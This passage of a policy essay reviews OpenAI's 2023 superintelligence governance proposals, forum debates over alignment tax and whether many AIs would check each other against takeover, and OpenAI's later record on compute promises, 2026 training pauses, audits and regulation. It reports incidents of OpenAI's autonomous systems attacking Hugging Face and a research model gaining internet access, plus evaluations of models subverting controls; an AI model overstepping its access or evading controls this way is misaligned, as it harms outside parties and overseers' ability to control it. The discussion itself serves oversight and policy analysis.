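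The dichotomy has not held up well. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models to act as agents, so progress on language models became the basis for the approach the defender feared instead of holding it off. Readable reasoning is still an advantage, but only to the extent that the written reasoning produces the answer.

The critic also asked why OpenAI favoured an international limit but did not add that it would try to agree on one with other laboratories in the meantime, unless a rival was already training something more powerful than GPT-4. Someone replied that a for-profit company cannot announce limits on its own prospects, and that competition would make any such promise obsolete. Others pointed out that OpenAI had capped its investors' returns for this purpose, but that the cap was so high that investors might sue long before the company reached it.

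None of this quite explains the omission. A conditional offer puts little burden on a company unless its rivals accept it, and if they do, the company does not fall behind. Competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, would be a better excuse. The post's voluntary first step concerned the future authority's requirements, not the yearly limit. The critic also wanted OpenAI to reconcile with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, so that safety knowledge would no longer be split between the two companies.

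Some commenters on the thread defended OpenAI. One pointed out that the yearly limit was itself a proposal to slow down. This commenter thought OpenAI was trying to do the right thing about safety while staying near the front, where it believed it had the most influence. On this view, the post described conditions under which OpenAI could slow down without making matters worse. The critic replied that OpenAI seemed willing to sacrifice a lot to avoid being the second-most impressive laboratory, and had never explained why. The critic would have had more faith in the company if a single alignment project had received the kind of staff support given to a main training run.

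Mowshowitz also thought an argument was missing from the same part of the post. It gave two reasons for building superintelligence, the benefits and the difficulty of stopping it, and he expected a third, a reason to believe that OpenAI could manage the risks. He said that if superintelligence was now hard to stop, this was largely OpenAI's fault. He quoted the response of Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, to the claim that nobody can stop it: "says the guy currently building the thing right in front of you".

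### Does stopping require surveillance?

A LessWrong commenter could not reconcile OpenAI's doubt in the post that even global surveillance could stop superintelligence with its hope that an authority could track compute and energy use around the world. The commenter worried that the authors were sceptical of, or even opposed to, efforts to stop dangerous AI. Someone replied that by "stopping" the authors meant stopping for ever, as opposed to slowing, regulating or pausing, and that almost everyone shared their view of a permanent stop.

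This reading removes the contradiction, and it fits the text. Watching the few largest training runs for some years is a smaller task than permanently preventing everyone from building something, because the computation required falls over time. At the halving rate assumed earlier, a training run that needs 10²⁶ operations would need only about 10²³ ten years later. A permanent ban would have to catch runs of that size, and many more people could afford them.

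If the authority OpenAI proposed lowered its threshold to keep pace, though, it would end up monitoring nearly as many people. The distinction between regulating and stopping is therefore sound for the first few years but steadily weakens after that.

Mowshowitz granted that an attempt to stop superintelligence development might fail, but thought "guaranteed to work" was the wrong bar if the default path would probably kill everyone. He wanted to compare the risk that stopping would fail with the risk that alignment would fail, and OpenAI had not said how hard it thought alignment would be. He also quoted Joe Zimmerman, who asked what would happen if present-day people could not solve the problem, and wanted a better plan than to "try to solve it anyway".

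### Would many AIs keep each other in check?

One LessWrong commenter rejected the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, and with it the case for tight control. The commenter argued that if everybody had a nuclear weapon, any one person could kill millions, because one bomb cannot cancel out another. A single malfunctioning AI, however, would face everybody else's AIs. For example, an AI that tried to launch nuclear missiles would have to get past other AIs guarding them.

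The commenter thought AIs with very different values would struggle to band together against people. He or she was drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, who treats an AI takeover as a kind of revolution, which needs a coalition. The commenter therefore wanted to spread the technology widely before anyone gained a decisive lead, and thought the joint project in OpenAI's post could do this by publishing its work or transferring it to member organisations. That would make the project nearly the opposite of an IAEA.

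The main objection concerned the alignment tax, meaning the extra cost, delay or loss of capability that comes with making a system aligned. The commenter's plan works only if everyone's AI is aligned with its owner. If alignment doubles the cost of a system, for example, a developer who skips it can run two systems for the price of a careful developer's one, and wide distribution would let careless developers do this. The objector wrote that unaligned AIs would then be basically guaranteed to overpower people and aligned AIs together, however much the unaligned AIs' values differ. Ensuring that those values differed would itself require heavy regulation.

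The first commenter replied that the alignment tax can be negative, meaning that alignment can make a model more useful. The commenter noted that ChatGPT is easier to use than the raw model beneath it because OpenAI trained it to do what users want, and that open-source developers copied the method to make their own models more useful. The commenter also argued that AIs with different goals will compete rather than form coalitions, since one that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to make coat hangers will both need wire. The objector answered that present training methods would not work on AIs that act as agents and understand their own situation.

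The two were measuring different things. ChatGPT shows that making a weak system helpful is worthwhile, but it tells us little about how hard it is to make a powerful system trustworthy when nobody is checking, which is what the dispute is about. The coalition argument is weak even if we accept its premises. The commenter conceded that enemies sometimes ally for a time, as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did, and a temporary alliance might be enough for a takeover. The example of the guarded missiles also favors the defenders. With a new pathogen, which Altman had named to Ossoff as a possible threshold, the attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defenders have to detect the pathogen, find a treatment and distribute it in time.

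### Regulatory capture

Marcus raised this danger at the hearing when Welch asked about the risks of an agency. He said that the government might appear to act while "it's more like greenwashing and nothing really happens", and that the burden might be so heavy that only the big players could bear it. Altman had just made a similar point about smaller companies.

Many people outside the alignment forums concluded that Altman wanted a "ladder pull", in which a leading company uses regulation to keep others from catching up. Brad Polumbo, in the *Washington Examiner*, saw business leaders' lobbying for any rules as a sign of something sinister. Oremus asked whether it still counts as regulatory capture if the government simply gives the industry control. Mowshowitz thought it fair to presume that any chief executive before Congress is saying what suits the company, but he doubted that this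 was the main explanation for Altman's testimony.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, called Altman's request "straightforwardly not the move for regulatory capture" in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced. He thought it deserved some applause, although it was not the policy he most wanted. Alexey Guzey observed that asking explicitly for the rules to spare small companies is a pretty stupid strategy for someone who plans to shut out smaller competitors. Hanson argued that policy towards dominant firms should not depend on how sincere their executives seem.

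The exemption for small developers can be checked against a specific threshold. Davidad, an AI researcher known by that name, suggested that regulation begin at 10²⁴ operations. He estimated that GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA would fall below this threshold and that GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's planned Claude-Next would exceed it. Belfield's figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 is 20 times the threshold. Davidad also wanted to count all the computation in a model's history, so a small model trained on GPT-4's output would count as a large one unless at least two trained people had understood and approved what went into it.

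A rule like this would burden the leading companies and leave most start-ups alone, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to shut out smaller competitors. But a start-up that wanted to outdo GPT-4 would have to cross the threshold and bear the cost of a licence with far less money than OpenAI has. Many of the companies below the threshold would also be OpenAI's customers. Altman told Booker that companies building products on OpenAI's models were how the technology was being "democratized", and that few companies could train the most advanced models. He saw some benefit in that, because the government would have fewer companies to watch.

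Another outside critic made the opposite complaint. Jabberwocking's *Should AI be regulated?* said the post revealed that Altman did not want anything regulated in practice, because superintelligence did not exist. Whether this is right depends on the compute threshold for regulation, which OpenAI did not give. At the 10²⁶ operations that Belfield uses, GPT-4 would have fallen below the threshold by a factor of five, and everyone else's models at the time would also have been exempt. OpenAI cannot have been both shutting out its rivals and asking for no regulation in practice, but without a threshold nobody could tell which charge was closer to the truth.

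Mowshowitz did not much mind that the rules might shut out smaller developers. He opposes most regulation, and wrote that he would oppose this too if AI did not threaten to kill everyone. Since he thought it did, he saw having fewer developers as an advantage, and was "pretty into shutting out the little guy". If anything, he worried that the proposal was too lenient towards open source. For somebody with his view of the risk, the serious kind of capture is what Marcus called greenwashing, where the regulator goes easy on the largest companies. The exemption would not prevent this. The independent audits that Altman described to Kennedy might, if the auditors do not depend on the companies for income or access.

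Mowshowitz also expected any actual law to favour insiders to some degree, whatever Altman intended, so the drafting was important. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* said the licensing proposal was not ready, and Mowshowitz agreed that Congress should take its time. He was alarmed that, as far as he could tell, nobody was working on the text. He planned to have his policy institute, which was about to get its first employee, look into drafting it.

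## Did OpenAI later act on its proposals?

OpenAI acted most on the proposals it could carry out alone, and its support for rules weakened as they came closer to binding it. Its May 2023 post had called for research into making superintelligence safe, and for safety requirements that companies would adopt first, followed by countries and eventually an international authority.

### The promise of 20% of compute

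On 5 July 2023, six weeks after the post, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on how to make a superintelligence safe, which the post had called an open research question. Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike led the team. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI admitted that it had no way to control a potentially superintelligent AI. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

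The team lasted ten months, until May 2024, when Sutskever and Leike both resigned and Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI was folding their team into its wider research. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received the promised compute. OpenAI's leaders reportedly turned down its requests for processors repeatedly, according to Quartz, which said the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Two years later, a *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share of compute at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

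The promise was smaller than it sounds, because it covered only compute "secured to date" and not what OpenAI bought afterwards. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and its total then tripled every year, the team's 20 units would be 6.7% of the total after one year and 2.2% after two, so a small share would not by itself prove a breach. But for 20 units to shrink to 2% of the total within the team's ten months, OpenAI's compute would have had to grow tenfold. OpenAI also had four years to deliver and might have planned to provide most of the compute late, but that defence is hard to sustain now that the team no longer exists, unless OpenAI counts other alignment work towards the promise.

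By August 2024 nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Tech Brew reports that in the *New Yorker* investigation, Altman said his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, but that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

OpenAI continued to work on alignment, though. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes training models to be more honest about their actions and looking for unsafe behaviour at more stages of training. It also reports that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. The resemblance to the 20% promised in 2023 is a coincidence. Monitoring protects against the models OpenAI has now, while the Superalignment team was supposed to find methods for systems that people can no longer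 supervise.

### Voluntary rules and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI soon took the voluntary step that the post proposed. In July 2023 it and six other companies promised the White House that they would test their models internally and externally before release. That autumn, in its update for the British government's AI summit at Bletchley, OpenAI announced a team to track catastrophic risks. In December it published its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2025) presents as central to meeting its commitments at the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

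OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closer than Altman's written answers to the list of tests that Kennedy had wanted. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development too. However, OpenAI applies these rules to itself. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

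The framework faced a serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in hacking. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards at a smaller scale. OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

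A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. Altman had suggested a similar isolation rule in 2015. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

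These episodes are the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. Altman had told the Senate that he expected OpenAI to have to stop someday, and it did, at what it called great cost to its research. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, which says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard aspirational. It was working on its own framework for the practice, which falls well short of asking a government to enforce it.

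The pauses were also much shorter than the yearly limit in the post would require. If capability doubles every four months, as in the earlier example, a limit of one doubling a year would mean pausing for eight months of every twelve. OpenAI's two pauses came to less than four weeks, and the first covered only part of its training. The leading companies signed a joint letter on "pacing" the frontier, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Still, by pausing on its own, OpenAI showed that a company can slow down before its rivals agree to.

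### Who checks the company's work?

OpenAI has also moved towards the independent audits that Altman requested at the hearing. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside it, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

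Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week check of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares this to contract work.

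The access is narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

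Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had dismissed him and two other safety researchers in October. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns. It told NPR that no standards yet exist for the assessors' work, that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz was glad the arrangement existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to make it, but thought it clearly did not meet the pledge.

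OpenAI says the assessments fulfil a promise it made to the White House. On 29 September, OpenAI and five other companies signed an agreement that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (*AISN #83*). It commits them to internal controls and independent audits. Duball describes the result as continued self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model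 safety’*).

Unlike in Altman's 2023 proposal, an auditor can find a model unsafe but no agency has the job of refusing it a licence.

### When governments wrote rules

In June 2023 *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. This conflicts less with Altman's Senate testimony than it first appears to. In a September 2022 paper, before the hearing, the company had argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, which fits Altman's testimony that he wanted strict rules only for more capable models. The final Act puts additional duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold much like the one he had described to Ossoff. OpenAI (2026) has since published a framework explaining how its practices align with the EU's code of practice and with California's Transparency in Frontier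 AI Act.

OpenAI's opposition to an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, is harder to reconcile with the testimony. The bill covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, so it exempted almost everyone except the leading companies. According to Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, it mainly required developers to tell the state that they were training such a model, share their safety plan and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophe. It did not require a licence. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

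On 8 May 2025 Altman testified at a Senate hearing on AI competitiveness chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. Instead of asking for federal rules, he called one kind of rule "disastrous". Accounts differ on which kind. According to a summary that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman was rejecting proposals to make developers vet their systems before release. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, says Altman was rejecting government approval before release. A developer can vet its own model, and OpenAI says it does, so opposing government approval would not mean opposing all tests. But such approval is close to what the licensing agency in Altman's answer to Kennedy would have given or refused. On Wildeford's account, Altman had therefore reversed his main request of 2023.

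Altman was open to some regulation. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation based on risk made sense to him. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." When Senator Brian Shatz asked whether having no rules would suit him, Altman answered that some policy was good, and that people want to board an aeroplane without testing its safety themselves. The example was odd for an opponent of prior approval, because governments certify airliners before they carry passengers. In his written answers of June 2023, Altman had used air travel to show that licensing was normal.

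Wildeford contrasted the 2023 hearing, under President Biden, where senators mainly discussed how to restrain AI, with the 2025 hearing, under Trump, where they discussed how to build more of it. His main guess was that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Mowshowitz was harsher. He saw the "final form of Altman's pivot to jingoism" and noted that catastrophic risk hardly came up at the hearing. Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal law to replace them.

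The American government has since acquired some of the power Altman asked for, but without the agency or the published tests. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this licensing in practice.

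OpenAI complied with the request. This shows that it will accept a government's say over a release when refusing might harm the company, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI favours the arrangement. Under the agency Altman proposed, a developer would have known what tests it had to pass. In November 2026, however, the administration was refusing to release information on its framework, according to The Information.

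### An authority for the world

At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again suggested an international authority, saying that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate AI. OpenAI has also taken part in voluntary international reporting. Its filing in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes how more than 100 outside testers examined an earlier model, GPT-4o, before its release. Countries can compare such filings, but the filings do not give inspectors access to data centres.

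So far, governments have only held talks. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The American treasury secretary described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement. The incident channel might be a useful beginning, since the two countries that would most need to accept inspection are now discussing accidents. They have not announced a threshold, an inspectorate or a limit on capability. OpenAI cannot create these by itself, so their absence is little evidence of whether it made its proposals in good faith.

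### The equity and the safety board

Altman told Kennedy in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, he said he had a very small amount through an old Y Combinator fund and had once had some through a fund run by Sequoia, another investor. He called the remaining stake insignificant to him. His answer to Kennedy was therefore true of shares he held directly but omitted his indirect interests. If the stake is as small as Altman says, it would hardly explain his views on regulation.

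The safety board that Altman described in his written answers did exist, but it is less clear how reliably it gave the most novel models their extra review. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* reports that the *New Yorker* investigation found that members of OpenAI's board of directors considered the safety reviews for GPT-4 incomplete. This suggests that Altman described to the Senate how the process was meant to work rather than how it had worked on the company's most important model.

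### Changed mind, changed politics or insincerity?

Altman explains the reversal as a change of view. He told Shatz that "as I've learned more about how the world works, I'm more afraid" that policy could go too far. He did not say what he had learned. If he had named a rule that did harm, or a way licensing would fail, others could check whether it justified the reversal. If his view really changed, there should also be signs of the change in OpenAI's internal papers from before it became politically useful.

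If Wildeford is right that Altman adapted to the politics of 2025, OpenAI's position should follow the administration's. The accord of September 2026 fits this, since OpenAI accepted audits and deadlines once the White House wanted them. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits less well, because Biden was still president. OpenAI said then that the federal government should act instead, but nine months later Altman resisted the strongest version of federal regulation. He may have changed his mind, or the preference for federal rules may have been a convenient reason to oppose a bill that was close to becoming law.

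Proving that the 2023 request was insincere from the start would require evidence from that spring, such as messages in which OpenAI's leaders expected licensing to fail, or lobbying against the agency while Altman was praising it in public. The European paper is not such evidence, because it concerned models that he openly wanted to exempt. A federal licensing bill that covered only the largest developers and that the White House opposed would be a good test of OpenAI's current position. Supporting it would have a downside for the company and would be hard to explain as going along with the White House. Opposing it would not settle whether Altman meant what he said in 2023, since he could have honestly changed his mind.
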